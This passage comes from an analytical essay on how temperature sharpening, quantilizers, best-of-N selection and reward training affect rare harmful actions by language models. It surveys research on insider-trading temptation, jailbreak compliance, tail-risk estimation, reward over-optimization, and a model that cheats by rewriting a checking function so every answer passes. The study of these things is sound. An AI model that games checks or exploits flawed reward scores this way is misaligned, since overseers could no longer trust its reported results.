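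Carey's conclusion applies to greedy decoding when the mode is itself very improbable. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as the exact size of a trade, any single value may have a probability of zero, so there is no bound on the loss. Long texts pose nearly the same problem. Even if greedy decoding picks 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−23 under the base distribution. An adversary could attach an enormous loss to that text without noticeably raising the average loss under that distribution.

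### Rare harms and common harms

These arguments assume an adversary who puts the harm wherever it does most damage. Real harms may come from other actions, so it matters which actions lose probability. An action loses probability when its multiplier, p(a)^(alpha − 1)/Z, is below 1, which means that p(a) is less than Z^(1/(alpha − 1)). For the traders at T = 0.5 this threshold is 0.46, so holding gains probability while buying and borrowing lose it. In the earlier example, where only borrowing did damage, the average damage falls from 10 units to 2.2, well under the cost bound of 13, and greedy decoding reduces it to zero.

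At alpha = 2 the threshold is the average probability of an action drawn from p. It rises toward p_max as the temperature falls, reaching 0.52 for the traders at T = 0.25. An action slightly less likely than the mode may therefore gain probability under mild sharpening but lose it under strong sharpening.

Sharpening reduces the probability of very rare actions by the largest factor. With the traders' value of Z and alpha = 2, a probability of one in a thousand falls to about one in 460,000, and a probability of one in a million falls to about one in 460 billion. MIRI gives the example of an AI system asked to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. If the base distribution makes such a plan very improbable, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, but may still choose it up to 1/q times as often as people would. A sharpened imitator would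 choose it less often than people do.

Sharpening makes harmful actions that people commonly take more common in the same way. If holding were harmful, say because the fund was collapsing, the sharpened trader would hold 78 percent of the time instead of 60, and the greedy trader would always hold.

So far each harm has been a single action. A harmful kind of text usually includes many possible texts, and sharpening whole texts compares individual texts rather than kinds. Suppose the base distribution contains 90 harmless texts with a probability of 0.01 each and one harmful text with a probability of 0.10. A tenth of draws are harmful, but the harmful text is the mode. At alpha = 2 the harmless texts contribute 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009 to Z and the harmful text contributes 0.01, so the harmful text's probability rises to 0.01/0.019, or 53 percent. At alpha = 4 it is 99 percent.

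We can call this stereotyped harm, since the harmful behaviour always takes the same form while harmless behaviour varies. Sharpening one token at a time can have the opposite effect. If the first token decides whether the text will be harmful, with probability 0.9 for harmless and 0.1 for harmful, then at T = 0.5 the probability of the harmful option falls to 0.01/0.82, about 1 percent. The effects reverse if the harm takes many forms and the harmless reply only one.

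| Texts in the base distribution | Harm before sharpening | Whole text sharpened (alpha = 2) | First token decides (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 harmless, 1 harmful | 10% | 53% | 1% |
| 1 harmless, 90 harmful | 90% | 47% | 99% |

The protection in the top row depends on the choice coming first. If each of the 91 texts began with a different token, the first token would decide the whole text, and sharpening token by token would also give 53 percent.

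A plausible real case is a passage that a language model has memorized from its training data. It has one exact wording, while an original reply could have thousands. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) points out that earlier work on extracting such passages mostly used greedy decoding, which may miss the most likely sequence. Greedy decoding might therefore fail to reproduce a memorized passage that whole-text sharpening would favour. Refusals may be a more welcome case of stereotyped text, since a chatbot can decline a request in a stock phrase but comply in many ways.

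### Measurements at different temperatures

Most experiments on temperature and misbehaviour use chat models, whose developers have trained them on more than human text. Their probabilities at T = 1 may therefore differ from those of human behaviour, but sharpening changes them by the same arithmetic. These experiments test token-by-token sharpening.

Lowering the temperature clearly reduced escalation in a wargame reported in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). A small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for peace negotiations and similar steps to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 at T = 1, 3.96 at T = 0.5 and 3.33 at T = 0.01. Between the highest and lowest temperatures, violent escalation fell by more than 80 percent and posturing by more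 than 40 percent. We would expect roughly this pattern if violent actions were rare and posturing more common. About half of the average score remained at T = 0.01, so the model's most likely moves were still somewhat escalatory. Adding an instruction to think about de-escalation reduced the score to 2.76 without any change in temperature. The experiment had only ten runs per setting, and its use of a single model limits how far the result generalizes.

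*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found a larger effect in a published scenario that tempts an AI agent to commit insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 percent of runs at T = 0 and 53.3 percent at T = 0.6, and the rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7 percent at T = 0 to about 30 percent at T = 0.7 and above. Repeated batches at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, far less than these changes.

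DeepSeek probably had many routes to an illegal trade, each less likely than its most likely way of staying within the rules. If it had instead made a single choice between trading and not trading, the illegal trade would have been the more likely option, since the model chose it 53 percent of the time at T = 0.6, and greedy decoding would always have taken it. Temperature hardly mattered for some other models in the same scenario. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never broke the rules at any setting, and a Mistral model consistently did.

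*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, and found that one model cheated more at lower temperature. This model had learned to cheat from demonstrations followed by reward training. It cheated in 85.0 percent of attempts at T = 1 and 96.3 percent under greedy decoding, always by rewriting the checking function so that every answer passed. Temperature had little effect on a second model, which had learned to cheat from reward training alone. That model usually cheated by changing the target number to match an expression it could produce.

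Several other studies found small effects or none:

- *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) counted female protagonists in stories by Qwen2.5-7B. The share rose only from 78.6 percent at T = 1 to 81.7 percent under greedy decoding.
- *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 22 percent of the software packages that six models recommended for the Rust programming language did not exist. Temperature had a small and inconsistent effect, in contrast to earlier findings for Python and JavaScript.
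- *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception by OpenAI models on ordinary questions, and its scores stayed much the same from T = 0 to T = 1.
- *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found almost no change in how strongly agents followed the majority at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. All three settings are already well below 1, so the comparison leaves out most of the effect of sharpening.

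Averaging over prompts can hide the effect of sharpening. Suppose a model makes a single two-way choice on each prompt, and behaves badly 20 percent of the time on one prompt and 80 percent on another. At T = 0.5 the rates become 6 and 94 percent, but the average stays at 50 percent. This may explain the story result. If every story had involved the same two-way choice, with a 0.786 probability of a female protagonist, greedy decoding would have made every protagonist female. Some prompts probably favoured women and others men.

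*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, with five runs at each of four temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The labels for a request's five runs disagreed for 7.8 percent of requests at T = 0 and for 19.4 percent at T = 1. Lower temperature made the models more consistent on each request but did not steadily reduce compliance. Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0 percent, which Larsen thinks may reflect less coherent answers.

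Some of the disagreement at T = 0 came from the hardware and the judge. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses for only 17.6 percent of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. The rates measured at T = 0 therefore only approximate those for true greedy decoding.

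### Rare behaviour that low-temperature tests miss

Because sharpening hides rare outputs, a test at low temperature can make a model look safer than it will be when people use it at T = 1, a common default. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models, taking one greedy answer to each question and then 10,000 answers at T = 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6 percent of the questions, but gave at least one harmful answer at T = 1 to 74.0 percent. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. The figures in each pair are not directly comparable, because 10,000 attempts give a rare answer many chances to appear. They still show that a model can refuse a question under greedy decoding and have a real chance of giving a harmful answer at T = 1, and a widely used model may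 receive similar questions many thousands of times.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws from a different model that produces the rare behaviour more often and then corrects for the difference:

1. They alter the target model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely.
2. They draw answers from the altered model and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
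3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often counts for one thousandth.
4. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of draws, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers.

With 500 draws, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, at which plain sampling would usually find no harmful answer. The method needs access to the model's weights, and its estimates depend on how accurately the judge identifies harmful answers. The estimates also varied widely with a question's wording. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but the highest estimate among 25 ordinary rewordings of the question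 was 19 percent.

A developer also has to allow for questions that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test question will elicit the behaviour, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. They convert each probability P to a score, −log(−log P). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of questions. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Because the fit uses only ten scores, the forecasts are sensitive to which questions are in the test.

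Greedy decoding doesn't remove this second source of rarity. It rules out unlikely answers to a given prompt, but for some unusual prompts the harmful answer may be the most likely one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies this case, in which the model always outputs its most probable token and only the prompts are random. Plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, because outputs that rare will almost certainly never appear in the sample.

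OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running a candidate model in more realistic conversation contexts before release to see how often undesired behaviour occurs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that this method loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. They instead estimate the probability in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, create variations on them, and repeat with a higher threshold each time. If a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold at each of three stages, the estimated probability of passing all three is one in a thousand.

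Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout. They looked for responses that ran on far too long or, in the open models, repeated themselves, and found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated from a mathematical distribution, so the failure probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often ordinary users would see such failures.

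## What does selecting by outcome do to rare and extreme actions?

Selecting by outcome makes a rare action more common if it scores well, along with any hidden harm it causes. Likelihood sharpening makes rare actions rarer, whether they are brilliant or disastrous. Experiments with reward models and machine translation show that high scores are often misleading in practice, but that strong selection can be worthwhile if the scoring method is good enough.

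### Five ways to do a job

Suppose a model that imitates office workers can do a job in five ways. Utility is what the employer measures, which doesn't include harm. One of the five, the extreme exploit, might be a fraud that makes the accounts look excellent.

| Action | Base probability | Utility | Hidden harm | Probability, 0.1-quantilizer | Probability, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.910 |
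| Mediocre work | 0.20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.074 |
| Excellent work | 0.09 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.015 |
| Corner-cutting | 0.0099 | 9 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.0002 |
| Extreme exploit | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.00000002 |

Multiplying each action's probability by its utility or harm, and adding up, gives the averages for each rule:

| Rule | Expected utility | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 4.92 | 1.10 |
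| Quantilizer, q = 0.8 | 5.40 | 1.37 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 8.19 | 10.99 |
| Best-of-10 | 7.14 | 10.94 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 9.91 | 109.9 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 10,000 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.90 | 0.002 |
| Greedy decoding | 5 | 0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer raises utility by two thirds and multiplies harm by ten. This is the largest increase the bound on harm allows, and the quantilizer reaches it because all of the harm lies in the best-scoring tenth of the distribution. The benefit and the harm come mostly from different actions. Excellent work supplies 7.2 of the 8.19 units of utility, while the exploit supplies 10 of the 10.99 units of harm. An employer who could tell the two apart would forbid only the exploit, but its harm is hidden and it scores higher than excellent work.

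Best-of-10 does almost as much harm for less utility, because it returns ordinary work about 35 percent of the time. It always picks the exploit when the exploit is among the ten samples.

Sharpening nearly eliminates the harm but gains almost no utility. At T = 0.5 the model does less mediocre work and less excellent work, and the effects on utility roughly cancel. Under greedy decoding, the model always does ordinary work. The reduction in harm depends on ordinary work being harmless.

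If one unit of harm cancels one unit of utility, plain imitation has a net value of 3.82. As q decreases, the net value of quantilizing rises to a peak of 4.03 at q = 0.8, then falls to −2.80 at q = 0.1. The employer sees only the measured utility, so they would think performance was improving throughout.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

Reward models show the same rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, whose labels are expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then used a proxy to pick the best of N answers and scored that answer with the gold model. As N increased, the chosen answer's proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell.

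Under best-of-N, the gold score fits the formula a·d − b·d², where a and b are constants for each proxy and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

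Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reward training also over-optimized the proxies, and adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this finding may depend on the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its results for 600 to 300,000 training comparisons fit well to a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each additional comparison helps less.

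A score can be high because the answer is good or because the score overestimates it, and picking the highest of many scores selects for both. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that under best-of-N and some similar methods, as selection gets stronger, expected true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once.

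A single turning point makes the best N easy to find if the developer has some true scores to calibrate against. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule, which draws one of the N candidates at random with a preference for higher scores. In one test they generated 60,000 responses to a prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5 percent of its scores. From about N = 50, the softer rule gave roughly 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N when its strength was well chosen. Where a proxy disagreed with the true reward across all its scores, it was best not to select at all.

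### How fast the errors grow

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy by a sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other is ε√N, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on answers from the base distribution. The paper also proves that in some cases best-of-N does fall short by about that much.

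The square root comes from the ceiling on multipliers. The average error under any selection rule equals the average, under p, of each answer's multiplier times its error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the root-mean-square multiplier under p. The mean squared multiplier under p equals the mean multiplier under the selection rule, which is at most N if no multiplier exceeds N, so the average error is at most √N times ε. The same argument gives ε/√q for a quantilizer, so taking the best hundredth of the answers can make the typical error ten times as large.

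Hard selection can help or hurt depending on the quality of the reward model. Huang and colleagues had the small model Phi-3-Mini answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with N = 8,192. Relative to plain sampling, selection with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent, while selection with a 7-billion-parameter one raised it by 13.1 percent. Checking an arithmetic answer is easier than judging an employee's conduct, so these results may understate the risk on tasks where more of the harm is hidden.

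Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large multipliers more heavily. With the weakest reward model, it changed accuracy by 0.9 percent, within the margin of error, and so avoided the loss. With the strongest, it gained 12.4 percent, slightly less than best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds that best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows, while a different method based on pessimism keeps improving.

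### When the score has extreme errors

A KL penalty is a weaker safeguard than a ceiling on multipliers when a few actions have extreme scores. For the office workers, reward training with a KL penalty of strength beta = 20 leads to the exploit about 1.1 percent of the time. At beta = 10 this rises to 57 percent, because the exploit's factor of exp(utility/beta) is then e^10, or about 22,000. Under the chi-squared penalty, the multiplier grows only linearly with the score. The beta values of the two penalties aren't strictly comparable, but the chi-squared penalty with beta = 10 leads to the exploit about 0.1 percent of the time.

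The KL divergence can also be small when the harm is large. Suppose a policy uses the exploit 1 percent of the time and otherwise imitates the workers. Its divergence from the base distribution is only 0.036 nats, yet its expected harm is about 100. The 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, more than sixty times as large, but its expected harm is only 11.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from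 that distribution.

The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c.
2. The average reward then increases by roughly c or more, because the policy receives at least t a fraction c/t of the time.
3. The divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/F), where F is the base probability of a reward above t.
4. Under a heavy tail, log(1/F) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. The constant c can be as large as we like.

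If the extreme rewards come from errors and true utility has a light tail, such a policy is no better than the base model in the limit. A quantilizer with a fixed q can't produce this policy, because the policy multiplies the probability of extreme rewards by (c/t)/F, which grows without bound.

Heavy-tailed error in the reward can still make a quantilizer useless if q is very small. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that draws at random from the actions whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is a quantilizer with q equal to the probability of exceeding it. Suppose the error is independent of true utility. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, average true utility returns to that of plain imitation as the threshold rises, because nearly every very high reward comes from one huge error. If the error instead has a very light tail and true utility has no upper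 limit, average true utility grows without limit.

The good outcome depends on the error being independent of quality. In a counterexample, quality follows a normal distribution, and the score has errors only for answers of middling quality. The errors average zero and have a light tail, but they are large enough that middling answers get all the highest scores. Selecting only the highest-scoring answers is therefore no better than not selecting.

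Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of heavy tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable under the base model that producing it 1 percent of the time would require about 13 nats of divergence, for a negligible gain. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization because errors and quality were not independent. Other rewards, such as financial returns, may be more dangerous because they are heavy-tailed. Capping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the cap.

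### Behaviour that the model cannot rule out

So far we have assumed that the base distribution accurately models what people do. But a learned model has to give some probability to behaviour absent from its training data, and reward training can find and amplify that behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove this for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express.

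Some events, such as the appearance of a new kind of road sign, never happen in the training data. For every program that explains how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until such an event and then predicts that people will start maximizing some utility function. The altered program is slightly longer because it has to describe the event, the utility function and a search for good actions. If this takes 20 more bits, the altered program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The training data can't lower its relative weight, because the two programs' predictions differ only after the event.

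After the event, an agent can therefore pursue near-maximal utility with a KL divergence of about 20 bits over its lifetime, even if no person would ever act that way. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows with the amount of data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A 0.1-quantilizer would be safer, since it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most one in 100,000.

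The cost bound would still be relative to the imitator, not to people. Suppose people never take some action, while the imitator and the trained agent each take it once in a thousand choices. The agent's divergence from the imitator can then be zero even though its divergence from people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without reward training. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which another model rated. It had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

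With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start, because once a few lines were empty, Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could follow this pattern only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

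A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to adopt with certainty a behaviour that has a base probability of e^−10, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student who had said things like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. They infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The experiment does not establish the whole theory, because the simplicity of silence did not come from the simplicity of maximizing the reward, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

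Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an action that people would never take gets zero probability. The proposal is theoretical, and no one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently.

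### Likelihood and quality in machine translation

Machine translation allows a direct comparison, because researchers can choose a translation by model probability or by a learned quality score and have professional translators judge both. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on news articles in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. To select by probability, they used beam search, which keeps several partial translations while looking for a complete one with high probability. To select by quality, they drew 1,000 translations of each sentence and chose between them with BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings.

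BLEURT rates a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, which is not available for new text. The method therefore uses minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares each candidate with all the others and picks the one with the best average score. Likely translations appear more often among the candidates, so the base distribution still affects the choice, and the method selects less purely by outcome than best-of-N with a reward model does.

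The translators counted 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor errors, so lower scores are better:

| English to German | Human error score | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | −11.5 |
| Chosen by BLEURT (version 0.1) | 1.57 | −18.7 |
| Chosen by BLEURT (version 0.2) | 1.66 | −24.4 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | −38.0 |

Selecting by the quality score, BLEURT, produced better translations than beam search, though they were much less likely under the model. The human translation was the best and the least likely. In one example, beam search translated the German "mit Ansage" word for word as "with announcement", whereas a human translator wrote "predictably", which is correct but far less probable under the model. Across the German-to-English translations, however, BLEURT's choices had only slightly fewer errors than beam search's, and the human translation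 had more errors than either.

The choice of score mattered a great deal. Freitag and colleagues also selected translations with YiSi, which measures similarity of meaning using word representations from another model and is not trained on human ratings. The English-to-German translations selected with YiSi had an error score of 2.45, worse than those from beam search.

Later work found that selection can exploit learned quality scores too. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many metrics. Selecting with MetricX, another learned metric, reduced the average MetricX error from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.66. Human raters, however, did not rate single-metric selection better than greedy decoding overall. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the method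 may favour fluent but inaccurate translations.

The results may differ from the earlier study's partly because Gemini's greedy translations probably left less room for improvement than those of a 2021 translation model. Combining several metrics worked better. An error that one metric misses is less likely to be missed by all of them. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters found the best such combination significantly better than greedy decoding.

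A separate metric can miss the problem because similar metrics share errors. In the experiments with Gemini, learned metrics overrated translations that other learned metrics had selected. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that using a metric to filter training data or choose translations distorts the scores of related metrics. For this reason, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects with one metric but evaluates with several others, and with human raters for English to Japanese.

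### Does a quantilizer gain power without danger?

Jermyn's trade-off is that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the same extent that it is more powerful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* illustrates this with a language model prompted to write as a good person with a given task. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Asking for an extremely capable person improves the results but also increases the damage that person could do by mistake.

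Taking the best of many samples also risks selecting a deceptive one. If the samples are scored for good biology, the winner may portray a biologist more able than any now alive, an ordinary biologist having the best insight of a lifetime, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. All three are rare under the base distribution, and the score may not distinguish them.

This argument is right about the guarantee, but the actual harm can be higher or lower than under plain imitation. If mediocre work were the harmful action in the office example, a 0.1-quantilizer would be both more useful and safer than plain imitation. Usefulness and safety trade off when the harmful actions are among those that score highly, as they would be if gaming the score were an effective way to raise it.

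A commenter on Jermyn's post agrees that quantilizing does not make a generative model safer, but says it was never meant to. The relevant comparison is with an agent that maximizes its score. In the office example, the 0.1-quantilizer does ten times as much harm as plain imitation but about a thousandth as much as the maximizer. The commenter adds that quantilizing helps only if the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require very hard selection. Of these two conditions, the commenter considers an unsafe base distribution the more serious problem.

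Another commenter suggests always asking for a fairly good biologist, while training the model on its own outputs so that the "fairly good" biologist it simulates improves. Jermyn doubts that this is safe, because a series of small improvements could still lead to a dangerous model. The doubt is reasonable, because if each round kept the better half of the outputs and the model learned them perfectly, ten rounds could make an action up to 1,024 times as likely as it was originally.

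We can also measure this selection in bits. In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so it takes about log2(1/q) bits to give the position of one. A quantilizer is therefore roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can communicate only log2(1/q) bits, with everything else about the strategy coming from the base distribution. For a 0.1-quantilizer this is about 3.3 bits, and each additional bit doubles the cost bound.

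A few bits of selection are enough if the base distribution is already competent. Suppose people steering a robot by remote control manage to make coffee half the time. Two bits, or q = 0.25, are enough to select only successful attempts. If the robot's movements were random, almost all of them would be useless twitching, and finding one that makes coffee would take so many bits that the cost bound would be too loose to be useful. Jermyn points out that gaining bits by sampling also takes a lot of computation. Best-of-8,192 gives 13 bits but requires 8,192 samples, and a larger model might be a better use of the same computation.

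## Can choosing the likeliest action serve the demonstrators' goals?

People usually act for reasons, so an action may be common because it works. A sharpened imitator might therefore pursue the goals of the demonstrators, the people whose behaviour it imitates. Under a standard model of human choice, this is exactly what happens, and halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the demonstrators' rationality. Under more realistic assumptions, sharpening also strengthens their habits and any mistakes they share. The best evidence comes from chess, where low temperature let models trained on weak players' games play better than any of those players, but a model trained on somewhat stronger players' games did not outperform the players it learned from.

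### Noisy but sensible choices

Suppose that people take action a with probability proportional to exp(beta × u(a)), where u(a) is how good the action is by their own standards and beta measures how reliably they pick the better option. (This beta is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) At beta = 0 people choose at random, and as beta grows they come closer to always taking the best action. Raising these probabilities to the power alpha and rescaling makes them proportional to exp(alpha × beta × u(a)), which describes people with the same goals whose beta is alpha times as large. At T = 0.5, alpha is 2, so the imitator acts like demonstrators who are twice as rational by this measure.

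If the stock traders chose this way, holding was their best option by their own standards. With beta = 1, buying was worse by log 2, or 0.69, and borrowing by log 6, or 1.79. On average, the traders' choices fell short of the best option by 0.39. At T = 0.5 the average shortfall is 0.17, and under greedy decoding it is zero. Under this model, sharpening cannot lower the demonstrators' average utility, because the average changes with alpha at a rate of beta times the variance of utility, and variance is never negative.

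The formula goes back to a 1959 theorem by the psychologist Duncan Luce, which *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) restates. Luce assumed that people offered any two options sometimes choose each one, and that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If a new rule banned borrowing, for instance, the traders would still hold twice as often as they bought. These assumptions hold exactly when there is a function v such that each option's probability is proportional to exp(v). Every logistic regression on choice data relies on this formula, according to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, and neuroscientists and psychologists use it under the name "softmax".

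But v need not be a utility, because any set of positive probabilities over a fixed list of options fits the formula if we set v equal to log p. Luce's theory can be tested only by seeing how choices change when the list changes. The objection therefore needs the further assumption that the log-probabilities measure what people want.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption deliberately. It looks for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a version in which the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A later form, which uses "causal" entropy, had become the most popular kind of inverse reinforcement learning by the time Gleave and Toyer wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal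 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They assumed that drivers balance time, safety, fuel and other costs, and used a fifth of the trips to learn weights for 22 features of roads and turns. On the remaining trips, the model's likeliest route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The drivers' common choices therefore contained information about their preferences beyond travel time. The method cannot determine those preferences completely, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

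An example from the same paper also helps show which kind of sharpening fits the objection. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One road out of A is route 3, and the other later forks into routes 1 and 2. If drivers choose noisily between whole routes, each route has a probability of one third, and sharpening whole routes leaves this unchanged, as it should. Sharpening one turn at a time favours the road that forks. Two thirds of drivers start on that road, but at T = 0.5 the imitator takes it 80 percent of the time. Suppose route 3 is slightly better and has a probability of 0.4, with 0.3 for each of the others. Greedy decoding still starts on the road that forks, because 60 percent of drivers take it, and so never uses the best route.

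If drivers instead choose at each junction by comparing the best route that remains after each possible turn, then turn-by-turn sharpening is the kind that makes them more rational.

### Reading a reward out of a language model

In 2025 two groups applied this reasoning to language models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, prove that a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities, solve a standard problem in inverse reinforcement learning. The problem is to find the scores Q that make the demonstrators' choices most probable, when each choice has a probability proportional to exp(Q). Ordinary next-token training maximizes the same probability, so the logits it produces are already a solution.

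The reward for a token is then its log-probability, plus a value for the text before it, minus a value for the text after it. When we add up the rewards over a complete response, these values cancel, except for one that depends only on the prompt. So ranking the responses to a given prompt by total reward is the same as ranking them by likelihood.

The proof works for any training text. If the text is full of mistakes, the reward is higher for writing that makes those mistakes. To show that the reward is worth pursuing, Li, Xu and colleagues also assume that the demonstrators were close to optimal, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists as a condition of the result. They warn that training a model on its own implied reward could amplify undesirable biases it picked up from its data.

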